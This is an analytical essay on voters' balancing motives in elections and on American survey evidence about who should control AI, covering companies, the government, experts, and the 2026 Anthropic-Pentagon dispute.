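From 1966 to 1969 the two largest parties governed together, so voters had almost no opposition to turn to. Leaving out those elections narrowed the gap for all parties from 2.8 points to 1.6, although it should, if anything, have strengthened the pattern. The gap disappeared when Kern and Hainmueller gave larger states more weight and looked only at the two largest parties, and it returned when they added economic measures, some of which cover only the years since the 1970s. Baethge, Dallendörfer and Kaiser (2019), in *Federal-level Government Participation and State-level Electoral Performance*, argue that studies based on actual German election results have important methodological problems.

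Punishment could also produce some of this gap, because voters know whom to blame when one coalition controls both houses, while a chancellor who faces a hostile Bundesrat can blame the opposition. Even so, the German results are the best evidence for balancing in real elections, because they mostly match a prediction that follows from balancing but not from the simplest version of punishment. They are also hard to explain as a peculiarity of American politics. Erikson and colleagues cite research that found similar losses for the national governing party in Canadian provincial elections.

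### Voters' motives in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, creating divided government under Donald Trump. Republicans had controlled the presidency and both houses, so either balancing or punishment would produce this result. A voter angry with Republicans about prices could not punish them at the polls without helping to divide control.

The best evidence on motives comes from the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose Trump* (2026) reports that about four in ten said they meant their congressional vote to oppose Trump, just under two in ten meant to support him, and about four in ten said he played no role. The share trying to restrain Trump in particular is therefore unlikely to have been much above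 40%, and it was probably much lower, because a loyal Democrat who votes against every Republican president would also have said they meant to oppose him.

PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that about seven in ten voters said Congress was not doing enough to provide checks and balances on the president. No party gets seven-tenths of the national vote, so some of these people must have voted for Republicans. About six in ten voters disapproved of Trump's performance. Even if all of them wanted stronger checks, roughly one voter in ten wanted stronger checks without disapproving of him. These voters are the most likely to have wanted power dispersed for its own sake, though the group could be smaller because both figures are rounded.

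The evidence that the economy motivated voters is stronger. About four in ten voters named it as the country's most important issue, while about three in ten named the state of democracy. In a separate Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of registered voters chose the cost of living as the main factor in their own vote, and 26% chose democratic norms. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that voters in an October AP-NORC poll wanted the new Congress to concentrate on costs and the war in Iran, not on Trump.

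About two-thirds of voters in the AP Voter Poll said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voters backed the Democratic candidate. These Democratic voters made up about 53% of all voters. Even if Democrats had won an extraordinary 60% of the national vote, this group would have cast almost nine-tenths of the party's votes. Very few Democratic votes can therefore have come from people who were content with Trump's economic policies but wanted Congress to restrain him.

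These answers probably exaggerate the role of the economy, because voters tend to blame a bad economy on politicians they already oppose. Brown (2010), in *Are Governors Responsible for the State Economy?*, used four surveys to show that people preferred to blame economic problems on officials from the other party. Some Democrats who blamed Trump for high prices would have voted against his party even if prices had been falling.

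But partisan blame doesn't explain why voters changed sides. CBS News (2026) exit polls found that most voters called inflation a hardship for the second election in a row. Economic complaints helped Trump win in 2024 but hurt his party in 2026, when some groups that had moved toward him moved back. Because the complaint stayed the same while the party in power changed, this looks more like voters punishing the party in power than balancing it.

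The economy was therefore probably the main reason for the swing, and the wish to restrain Trump a smaller one. The election can't settle the wider argument about balancing, because Alesina and Rosenthal predicted that the president's party would lose votes even in a boom, and 2026 was not a boom. The president's party gained House seats in the 1998 and 2002 midterms, but Kern and Hainmueller would not reject the theory over one or two elections, which shouldn't be enough to confirm it either.

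### What carries over to AI

Voters need to know little to balance. This is the most useful finding for AI, though any application to AI is an inference. Erikson and colleagues note that the motive could be a simple belief that no party should hold all the major offices. Someone with that belief needs to know only which party holds the governorship. By the same reasoning, people could balance control of AI knowing only who already holds it.

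It is harder to know who holds power over AI than who holds power in a state government. The ballot shows each candidate's party, and a governor stays in office for years. By contrast, in June 2026, control over who could use Anthropic's newest models passed from the company to the Commerce Department and back within three weeks. People who noticed only part of this could reasonably disagree about whether the company or the government had too much power.

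Elections also give a small group of balancers influence that they would not have over AI. Erikson and colleagues calculated that if seven battleground states with Republican governors had elected Democrats instead, up to 4% of the presidential vote in each could have moved to Mitt Romney in 2012. That would have been enough to swing 102 electoral votes and defeat Barack Obama. A 4% shift in a poll about AI would barely change the result, and nobody would gain or lose power because of it.

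Researchers could detect balancing involving governors and presidents because states had held hundreds of elections for the same offices, often decided by tiny margins. Control of AI never appears on a ballot, so there are no close results to compare.

Repeated surveys could partly make up for this missing evidence. If people balance, support for limits on the government should rise after it takes more control over AI, even if nothing goes wrong, and support for limits on companies should rise when the government steps back. If people only punish failure, their answers should change after an accident or an abuse of power, whoever was responsible, and stay about the same after a smooth transfer of control.

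## Whether people want one controller of AI or several

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, have come closest to asking Americans this question. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports their survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it was for a responsible body, such as the US government or a nonprofit, to oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher, and 48% answered 10.

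They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. People had to pick one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

"None of the above" was the most common answer, and more than half of the people who chose something else picked one of the two partnerships. At least about a fifth of the sample must therefore have rejected every option. Each partnership drew fewer people than "none of the above", so the two combined drew less than twice as many. They could make up over half of the remaining answers only if "none of the above" drew about 20% or more.

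Sargent and colleagues suggest that Americans may see cooperative arrangements as more legitimate than control by one government or by private firms. The survey supports the balancing view less than it first appears to.

### Whether a partnership is a check

Partners share control, but they don't necessarily restrain each other. In the proposals Sargent and colleagues had in mind, a public-private partnership might be a group of technology companies, universities and government laboratories that run powerful models together. A multinational partnership might license the organizations allowed to run such models, or run them itself as a jointly funded institution, similar to CERN, the physics laboratory funded by European governments. Respondents saw only the short labels, but they were asked who should operate AI, and a partnership that operates AI is a single operator with several owners.

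Under Madison's system of checks and balances, officials had a motive to resist one another. But if a company and a federal agency jointly ran a model that caused harm, both would have a motive to protect the project by keeping quiet about the harm.

Sargent and colleagues also estimated how people's other opinions related to whether they chose each answer or "none of the above", adjusting for age, sex and income. The table converts their estimates into odds, meaning the number who chose an answer divided by the number who chose "none of the above".

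| Answer | Change in odds for each extra point of importance given to monitoring | Odds for someone who answered 10, as a multiple of the odds for someone who answered 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 23% higher | 2.3 |
| US government | 12% higher | 1.6 |
| Public-private partnership | 2% higher (could be chance) | 1.1 |
| Private firms | 9% lower | 0.7 |
| No oversight necessary | 27% lower | 0.3 |
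| Foreign government | 31% lower | 0.2 |

People who cared a lot about oversight were no more likely to choose the public-private partnership than people who cared little, even though it was the only option that clearly gave both companies and government a role. They were more likely to choose the US government or the multinational partnership, and less likely to choose private firms. This looks more like a wish for public authority over companies than a wish for companies and government to restrain each other.

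Policy balancing could also produce this pattern, because people who want strict rules may see a partnership with companies as too lenient. Power dispersion explains it less well, because people who feared a single controller should have liked the partnership however strict they wanted the rules to be.

Support for the multinational partnership is harder to interpret. Some people may have chosen it because they didn't want any one country to control AI, which would mean they wanted power dispersed among governments. Others may have thought that a national regulator couldn't stop a company from moving to a country with weaker rules. The survey can't separate these reasons. Most respondents also wanted the United States to lead, with 72% rating American leadership in AI at 6 or higher.

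### The people who chose none of the options

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion, and one of their results supports this. People who thought American leadership in AI was important were more likely to choose each of the other answers, even a foreign government, over "none of the above". A likely explanation is that "none of the above" attracted people who weren't very interested in the subject, since enthusiasm about American leadership would be a strange reason to trust a foreign government with AI.

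But some of the people who chose "none of the above" probably did have an opinion, because the more people valued monitoring, the more likely they were to choose that answer over private firms. The second question also left out some obvious candidates, such as scientists, independent experts and a nonprofit, which the first question had mentioned as a possible overseer.

Other surveys suggest that this was a serious omission. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that favors strict limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). When it asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, international scientific organizations came first, with national government agencies a close second. About half of adults favored a scientific organization of some kind. The companies developing the technology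 came fourth, according to the institute's more detailed report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). They came first among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do.

Anthropic (2026) found the same preference for experts in a much larger survey, which YouGov ran in November and December 2025 with 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. In that survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 20% trusted the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local governments and 15% AI companies, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to want the figure for AI companies to be low.

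Experts also lead in Fathom's *AI Governance*, a 2026 poll by a nonprofit that wants outside experts to have a larger role in overseeing AI. In that poll, 71% trusted independent experts, followed by tech companies at 61%, federal agencies at 51% and elected officials at 37%. Companies did much worse in Anthropic's survey, probably because the questions measured different things. Fathom asked about ensuring that AI has guardrails, which is partly an engineering job, while Anthropic asked about making decisions, which is closer to holding power. People may think that companies know how to make a model safe without wanting them to decide whether it is safe enough. Some of the gap may also come from wording, since Fathom asked about "tech companies", which most people deal with every day, and Anthropic asked about "AI companies".

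The popularity of experts doesn't show whether people want control divided. A panel of scientists could act as a check by inspecting models and reporting to a regulator, or it could be a single authority that decides everything. Both would appeal to someone who trusts scientists. Anthropic also asked people to choose the three actions that would do most to ensure AI serves humanity, and only 29% included independent watchdogs with real power. More chose making AI companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%). Liability does give courts power over the companies, but only after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't restrain the government.

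Americans have little confidence in their own government to regulate AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's HAI institute, includes international surveys by Ipsos and Pew from 2025. In the Ipsos survey of 30 countries, an average of 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country. Pew asked about regulating AI effectively and found Americans more evenly divided, with 44% trusting their government and 47% not. Almost as many Americans, 43%, trusted the European Union.

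Widespread distrust is a good reason to divide power over AI among several candidates and give them the means to stop one another. But people who distrust every candidate may instead want a better one, want the technology stopped, or choose "none of the above".

### Who controls AI and what the rules are for

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much people care who controls AI by making them weigh the choice of controller against the purpose of the rules. Surveys that ask only about controllers can't show this. In a conjoint experiment in December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

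Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, would be developed by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level.

A proposal's purpose mattered most. Aiming for safety instead of innovation raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by 12.5 percentage points. Development by the government instead of companies added only 2.9 points, as did making the proposal international instead of national. These are averages, and the effects varied widely between countries, as the table shows in percentage points. A minus sign means people tended to prefer the alternative, and an asterisk marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

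| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

China is the exception, since people there cared far more about government control than about safety. Brazilians slightly preferred the companies. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private regulation where the state is less able to manage a complex technology. They also note that China and the United States, which have the most powerful AI industries, were the only countries that didn't favor international rules.

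For Americans, whether rules were meant for safety or innovation mattered six times as much as whether the government or companies developed them. By these estimates, Americans would choose national rules that companies developed for safety about 57% of the time, and national rules that the government developed for innovation about 43% of the time. This is some of the best evidence for the risk-control view. People who saw AI as a risk to society also put more weight on safety than others did, but their views on who should regulate AI differed much less.

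The effect of question order also suggests that opinions about control are weak. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people the workplace, policing and warfare proposals in random order. Compared with the first set people saw, the preference for government over companies was 4.0 points larger in the second and 2.9 points larger in the third. Since it averaged 2.9 points overall, it must have been only about half a point in the first set. The preference for safety didn't change reliably. People seem to have already had a view about safety, but to have formed one about government and companies while answering.

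The experiment may still understate how much people care about control. Each proposal came with a stated purpose, but people worry about who writes the rules partly because they doubt the writer's motives. Someone who distrusts OpenAI probably expects it to write weak safety rules. If that person believed the stated purpose, they had much less reason to object to company control.

### Why either/or questions miss a wish for shared control

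Lundgren and Tallberg limited each feature to two options to keep the comparisons manageable, so respondents could not choose shared control by government and companies. Those who wanted shared control had to pick one or the other, and their answers tended to cancel out.

A narrow gap between government and companies, like the one in the experiment, could mean that most people want balance, that they are sharply divided, or that they don't care. Suppose that 60 of 100 people want companies and government to restrain each other, 21 want the government in charge and 19 want the companies in charge. If the 60 split evenly when forced to choose, the government wins by 51 to 49. The result would be the same if nobody wanted shared control and 51 people wanted the government in charge while 49 wanted the companies.

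The preference for government over companies was larger for policing (4.6 points) than for the workplace (0.6 points, which could be chance). This seems to be only weak evidence against a desire to disperse power. Someone who feared concentrated power should be uneasy about the government writing the rules for its own police, but the only alternative offered was to let technology firms write them. A person who wanted a court or an elected council to supervise both could not choose that.

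A conjoint experiment can detect some nonseparable preferences, because it shows whether the appeal of one feature depends on another. Someone worried about one government becoming too powerful might accept government regulation more readily if many countries had to agree on it. Lundgren and Tallberg tested for this and found that the preference for government over companies was about the same for national and international rules. There is therefore no sign that this worry shapes preferences widely, although people with opposite views could have canceled each other out. Adding a third option, such as rules that a regulator writes and companies can challenge in court, would test for shared control more directly.

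When Fathom asked people to choose between shared decision-making and leaving decisions to companies, they preferred sharing by 53% to 35%. But as with split control in the election surveys, someone who wanted one side in sole charge, here the government, would also choose sharing as the closer of the two options. The 53% is therefore better read as a rough ceiling on support for shared control than as an estimate of it. To estimate that support, Fathom would also have had to ask people to choose between shared decision-making and leaving decisions to the government.

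Another Fathom question shows that support for sharing control can fall when people see what their country would give up. In the poll, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, until its risks are better understood. But only 49% preferred international coordination, while 41% wanted the United States to keep full control of its own course. Fathom reports that support for coordination falls sharply when the question states that the country would give up some control. RAND's question didn't mention this loss, which may be why a multinational partnership did well there while Americans in the seven-country experiment had no clear preference for international rules. Any real check on power takes something away from whoever holds it, so a question that leaves out the loss will probably overstate support.

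Even with more options, a poll can't show whether people want several controllers if they can pick only one. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. The tech industry came first with 28%, but 61% chose some part of government: 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The poll doesn't show how many people wanted to divide the work, for example by having Congress write the rules, the states add to them and the industry do the testing.

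The low figure for the president, 11%, is more informative. Far more Americans than that approved of Donald Trump at the time, so most of his supporters probably chose somebody else to oversee AI. On the partisan view, more of them should have chosen him. Women and voters under 30 were more cautious about AI than men and voters aged 65 and over, but they leaned toward letting the tech industry oversee itself, while men and older voters leaned toward Congress. That pattern is hard to explain on the strong-authority view.

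### Taking the lead and having the last word

People can want one body in charge and still want others to keep some power. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were unsure. Although the president was a Republican, Democrats favored federal leadership by a wider margin (57% to 15%) than Republicans did (48% to 15%).

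A month before the Annenberg survey, a Morning Consult poll of about 1,800 people for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large tech companies, found that 57% thought states should be able to pass laws on AI, while 24% thought the federal government should prohibit it. Since only 15% of Annenberg's respondents wanted the states to lead, many people must want the states to keep the power to pass their own AI laws under federal leadership.

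This is the best sign in any of these surveys that people accept more than one holder of power over AI, though the question's wording somewhat exaggerates their support. The option that let states pass laws mentioned "local needs and concerns", while the option that stopped them mentioned sparing companies a patchwork of regulations, which is a less sympathetic reason. Letting states add their own rules also gives companies more rules to follow without letting a state block a federal decision, so people who just wanted as much regulation as possible would have supported the state option too.

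Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026, while Anthropic's two newest models were offline because of the Commerce Department's letter. When asked who should have final authority if the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49% of respondents chose the government and 15% chose the company. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) chose the government at almost the same rate, which is hard to reconcile with the partisan view.

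When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, however, more people chose companies than the government. The two results are consistent if people want companies to do the safety work and the government to settle disputes about it. That arrangement is closer to the strong-authority view than to checks and balances, because the government would restrain the companies without being restrained itself.

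Yet many who would give the government final authority don't seem to trust it much. Verasight also asked whether people would trust the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. Only 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, so more than half chose neither. Comparing the two questions shows that at least 19% of adults wanted the government to have final authority in general but didn't say they trusted it more than Anthropic. They may think somebody has to decide and an elected government has the best claim. They are also the people most worth asking whether a court should be able to overrule the government, because they want it to have final authority but don't seem to fully trust it.

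No pollster appears to have asked the conditional or ranking questions about AI that researchers have used to find true supporters of divided government. The AI Policy Institute came closest to a ranking in its June 2026 survey of likely voters, which compared several AI policies in pairs. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and the option of having no regulation lost every time. Paired comparisons show which option would beat all the others, even if few people would have named it first. But the institute compared rules, not controllers. The same method could be used to compare government control, company control, an independent body and an arrangement with mutual vetoes, which would show whether mutual vetoes were most people's favorite or only their second choice.

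### Fear of concentrated power

In a March 2025 YouGov survey cited by the Future of Life Institute, 74% of adults were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies, twice the share who were concerned that it could end the human race (37%). CBS News found that large majorities think AI companies promote the technology partly to gain more power for themselves.

Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a July 2026 YouGov poll of about 1,200 adults in which 71% thought tech companies had too much power and 2% thought they had too little. In the same poll, 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against them and 3% opposed it. The Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 mostly smaller companies that stand to gain from such action, commissioned the poll. Antitrust action, which can break up a company or stop a merger, would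 divide control of AI among more developers, but none of them could stop another from releasing a dangerous model.

The Future of Life Institute's survey shows why high levels of concern should be interpreted cautiously. It asked whether each of six possible dangers was a good reason not to develop AI that can match human experts. 63% said yes for a massive concentration of wealth and power, but all six dangers, including mass unemployment and military surveillance, scored between 59% and 64%. For superhuman AI, 65% considered the concentration of power in whoever creates it a good reason, and the other five dangers scored about the same. Most people who worry about concentrated power in AI seem to worry about everything else on the list too, as the risk-control view would predict.

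Respondents who knew more about AI were more concerned about concentrated power. Among those with the best knowledge of what AI can already do, 75% considered concentrated power a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with the poorest knowledge. But the more knowledgeable respondents were also more concerned about the other dangers, so knowledge seems to raise worry in general.

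Nearly all of these questions concern the power of companies, and a strong regulator would satisfy someone who fears only companies. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which voters considered big technology companies a greater threat to the country than big government. That result fits the strong-authority view well, although voters who feared both had to say which they feared more.

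The Tech Oversight Project's poll gives a better idea of whether people also distrust the government's use of its power over AI. Asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policy, 49% said large tech companies and only 7% said ordinary consumers and families. In the same poll, 54% thought the Trump administration was too close to those companies, while 26% thought it wasn't. Those who think it is too close have a reason to fear a single government authority even if they worry only about the companies, because they expect the companies to end up running it.

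## Whether companies and government should restrain each other

Anyone who believes in checks and balances should want the government to be able to stop an AI company and the company to be able to refuse the government. Most polls on AI cover only restraints on companies. But early in 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led several pollsters to ask when a company should be able to refuse the government.

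### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

The Pentagon had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since March 2025 under terms that restricted mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That September it demanded the right to "all lawful uses". *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes a court filing in which Anthropic says it offered to drop every restriction except those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026 for the company to agree. The day before, Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026).

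Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Governments had historically reserved such labels for Chinese and Russian firms such as Huawei and Kaspersky, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). Anthropic sued on 9 March.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the courts have disagreed about the designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" and blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s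 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found no retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic says it can't alter or shut down Claude once the military has installed it on classified systems. The Pentagon answers that the company could still change each new version before installation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

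A court reviewed and partly overturned the Pentagon's actions, so checks worked better in this case than in June, when Commerce withdrew its order against Anthropic's newest models before any judge could rule on it. But the first ruling took more than five months, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Anthropic's refusal was also a weak check on the Pentagon, because it covered only Anthropic's own models. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon within days. Chatham House points out that sellers of technology very often restrict its use, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can look elsewhere. A single developer can't stop a surveillance program by withholding its model unless its competitors also refuse or a law forbids the program.

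### What the polls asked

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% thought companies had a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government wanted to use them differently. When asked to choose, 53% said companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access.

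The 67% overstates support for a company's power to refuse, because some people who said companies had a responsibility to set limits didn't also say that companies should be allowed to restrict the military. This group made up at least 14% of adults and at least 22% of Republicans.

The survey also asked whether penalizing Anthropic was government overreach that set a dangerous precedent, or was necessary for national security. Among people who had heard of the dispute, 50% called it overreach and 35% called it necessary. Among all adults, the figures were 47% and 29%, so people who had not heard of the dispute must have favored Anthropic by a slightly wider margin than those who had. They had little to go on except the question, and its strong phrase "dangerous precedent" may have influenced their answers. Most adults (56%) had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

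Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) describes a poll of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, after the designation. Respondents were asked what should happen if a company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Of those polled, 42% said the company should decide regardless of what the military wants, 23% said the two should compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agrees.

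This is one of the few AI polls that offered a middle option, and fewer than a quarter of voters chose it. The 42% who chose the company gave it the last word, which isn't a balance of power either. Many of them may not have been thinking about how power should be divided. They may simply think that whoever makes a product can set terms for its use, as a landlord can forbid tenants to run a factory in an apartment. Some Trump voters also reasoned from contracts but reached the opposite conclusion. They commented that Anthropic had taken the Pentagon's money and so couldn't dictate how the Pentagon used what it had bought.

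None of the three answers gave a role to Congress or the courts, but people who chose "something else" often called for congressional oversight. There can't have been many of them, since "something else" and any undecided voters together made up only 18% of the sample. Still, people who think of an answer the pollster didn't offer usually care about it.

Data for Progress polled 1,251 likely voters on 6 to 8 March for Demand Progress, an advocacy group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance. The group's *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53% thought the government should not be able to compel companies to provide unrestricted access to AI for military operations, and 66% said the same when the purpose was analyzing citizens' personal data.

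Over the same three days, Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults for the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75% wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force, and 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented surveillance of citizens. These questions are about what the military should do with AI, so the results can't show whether people think a company should be the one to prevent misuse. The nonprofit's president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation.

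The sponsors' views don't seem to have affected the results much. The think tank and the campaign group used different wording and samples, and each found that 53% sided with the company on a question about military access. In early March, a modest majority probably supported a company's right to refuse the Pentagon, at least for the uses in dispute.

### Principle, party or the uses themselves

The table shows the share of each party that took the company's side on five questions.

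| Question | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagrees | ITIF | 73% | 65% | 8 points |
| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses | ITIF | 58% | 43% | 15 points |
| Penalizing Anthropic is overreach (people aware of the dispute) | ITIF | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
| Oppose using emergency laws to force companies to comply | ITIF | 57% | 29% | 28 points |
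| Side with Anthropic over Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% | 64 points |

The parties nearly agree on a general duty, but they move apart as the questions get closer to what the administration was doing. The first four rows come from one survey on one day, so neither events nor a change of sample can explain why the gap grew from 8 points to 28. The jump to 64 points has several possible causes, since Change Research named Hegseth, interviewed registered voters instead of all adults, and polled after Trump had publicly attacked the company.

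The partisan view explains this well. A Republican can agree that companies should set limits, then support a Republican administration when it threatens to override a limit. Among Republicans, 54% favored using emergency laws to make AI companies comply. Many Democrats may have been just as partisan, since 78% sided with Anthropic against Hegseth but only 58% would let companies restrict uses in general. None of these pollsters asked whether a company should be able to refuse a Democratic defense secretary.

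Party affiliation can't fully explain these views. When Demand Progress asked about access to citizens' personal data, 52% of Republicans opposed letting the administration compel it, even though most Republicans supported that administration. Independents sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 60% to 17%.

Opposition also depended on how the AI would be used. Demand Progress's two questions involved the same government, the same companies and the same kind of compulsion, yet opposition was 13 points higher for personal data than for military operations. At least 13% of voters therefore answered the two questions differently, and at most 53% opposed compulsion in both cases. The two uses Anthropic had picked were also unpopular. In the ITIF survey, only 21% of adults wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. In the same survey, 54% thought AI-powered mass surveillance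 was too dangerous and violated privacy and civil liberties, while 30% thought it was necessary for safety.

Someone who supports a company's right to refuse on principle should also support that right when the company refuses something popular. Suppose OpenAI declined to let the military use its models to find foreign hackers inside hospital networks. If support for the company stayed near 53%, most of it would have to come from the principle. If support fell to 20%, most of the support in March was probably opposition to surveillance and autonomous weapons. No pollster appears to have asked about such a case.

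When ITIF asked whom people trusted most to make decisions about AI, an independent scientific or ethics review board led with 22%. The military and AI companies had 14% each, and 25% of people weren't sure. Since 53% would let companies restrict uses, at least 39% of adults would give companies this power without trusting them most. This looks Madisonian, because Madison didn't assume that officials were virtuous either. But it is limited evidence, since a person can trust a review board most and still trust companies a good deal.

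### When the government was the cautious side

Anthropic wanted tighter limits than the government did in the Pentagon dispute, but in June the Commerce Department wanted the tighter limits, and Anthropic thought its models were safe enough to stay on the market. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) ran on 18 and 19 June, while the models were offline, and appears to be the only poll from that period with a question about the withdrawal. In it, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say whom they trusted to judge the model's safety. Among the rest, about twice as many trusted the government as trusted Anthropic.

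Republicans chose the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, and Verasight reports that Democrats also trusted the government more. In March, by contrast, Democrats had sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78% to 4%. The company and the president were the same in both cases, so a Democrat who only wanted to obstruct Trump would have backed Anthropic both times.

The wording may account for some of the change. "The U.S. government" could bring to mind career safety officials, whereas "Secretary Hegseth" refers to one controversial man, and far more people declined to take a side in June. But both results would also fit if people tend to side with whoever wants the tighter limit, as the risk-control view predicts. That view would explain, too, why far more people wanted the government than the companies to have the final say in safety disputes.

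A public that always backs the more cautious side would in effect support something like mutual vetoes. A company could refuse a dangerous use, the government could block a dangerous release, and the stricter of the two would prevail in each case. Some people clearly accept both powers, and the polls allow a rough estimate of how many.

In Verasight's survey, 81% supported a federal power to keep an AI system off the market once it has turned out to be risky, and 19% were opposed. In ITIF's survey, 53% said that companies should be allowed to restrict uses, and 47% did not. If the two samples represent the same public and opinion didn't change between February and June, at least 34% of adults accept both powers, because the 19% and the 47% together make up at most 66%. The share could be as high as 53%. The same calculation gives at least 41% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans.

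These minimums may be a little high. Verasight didn't offer a "not sure" answer to this question, so some of the 81% may have had no real opinion, and it is hard to oppose blocking a system already found to be risky. Even so, roughly a third of Americans seem willing to let companies and government say no to each other. This is the closest thing to a count of people who want limits on both, although it combines answers from different people.

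Both of these are powers to stop something. Checks and balances also require a way to challenge a stop that is mistaken or malicious, such as an order that a president issues to punish a company for its politics. Judge Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its views. The polls offer little support for companies on this point. Verasight's question about the final say offered only "the government", "the companies" and "not sure" as answers, so people who would have preferred a court had to choose something else. Nobody appears to have asked whether a judge should have approved the June order before it took effect.

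Many people also suspect the companies' motives. When Verasight asked about regulations that AI companies have proposed, 43% said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favoring established firms and blocking competition, and just 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public. People with this suspicion might applaud Anthropic for refusing to help with surveillance and still doubt its claim that a model is safe to sell.

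### Big Tech and big government

In a poll from 12 to 15 June, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. More chose Big Tech, by 52% to 47%. Fox News reports that big government led by 58% to 35% in 2019, so the margin shifted by 28 points in seven years.

Trump was president both times, so a change of party in the White House can't be the cause. Fox's Democratic pollster, Chris Anderson, attributes the shift to the rapid growth of institutions that are largely unaccountable to the public. AI is a plausible part of this, but "Big Tech" also includes social media and online shopping, and the question didn't mention AI.

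Because the question measures which threat seems larger, answers can shift toward Big Tech when fear of technology companies rises, even if people are no more comfortable with government than before. The share choosing Big Tech rose by 17 points, while the share choosing big government fell by 11 and the share giving neither answer fell from 7% to 1%.

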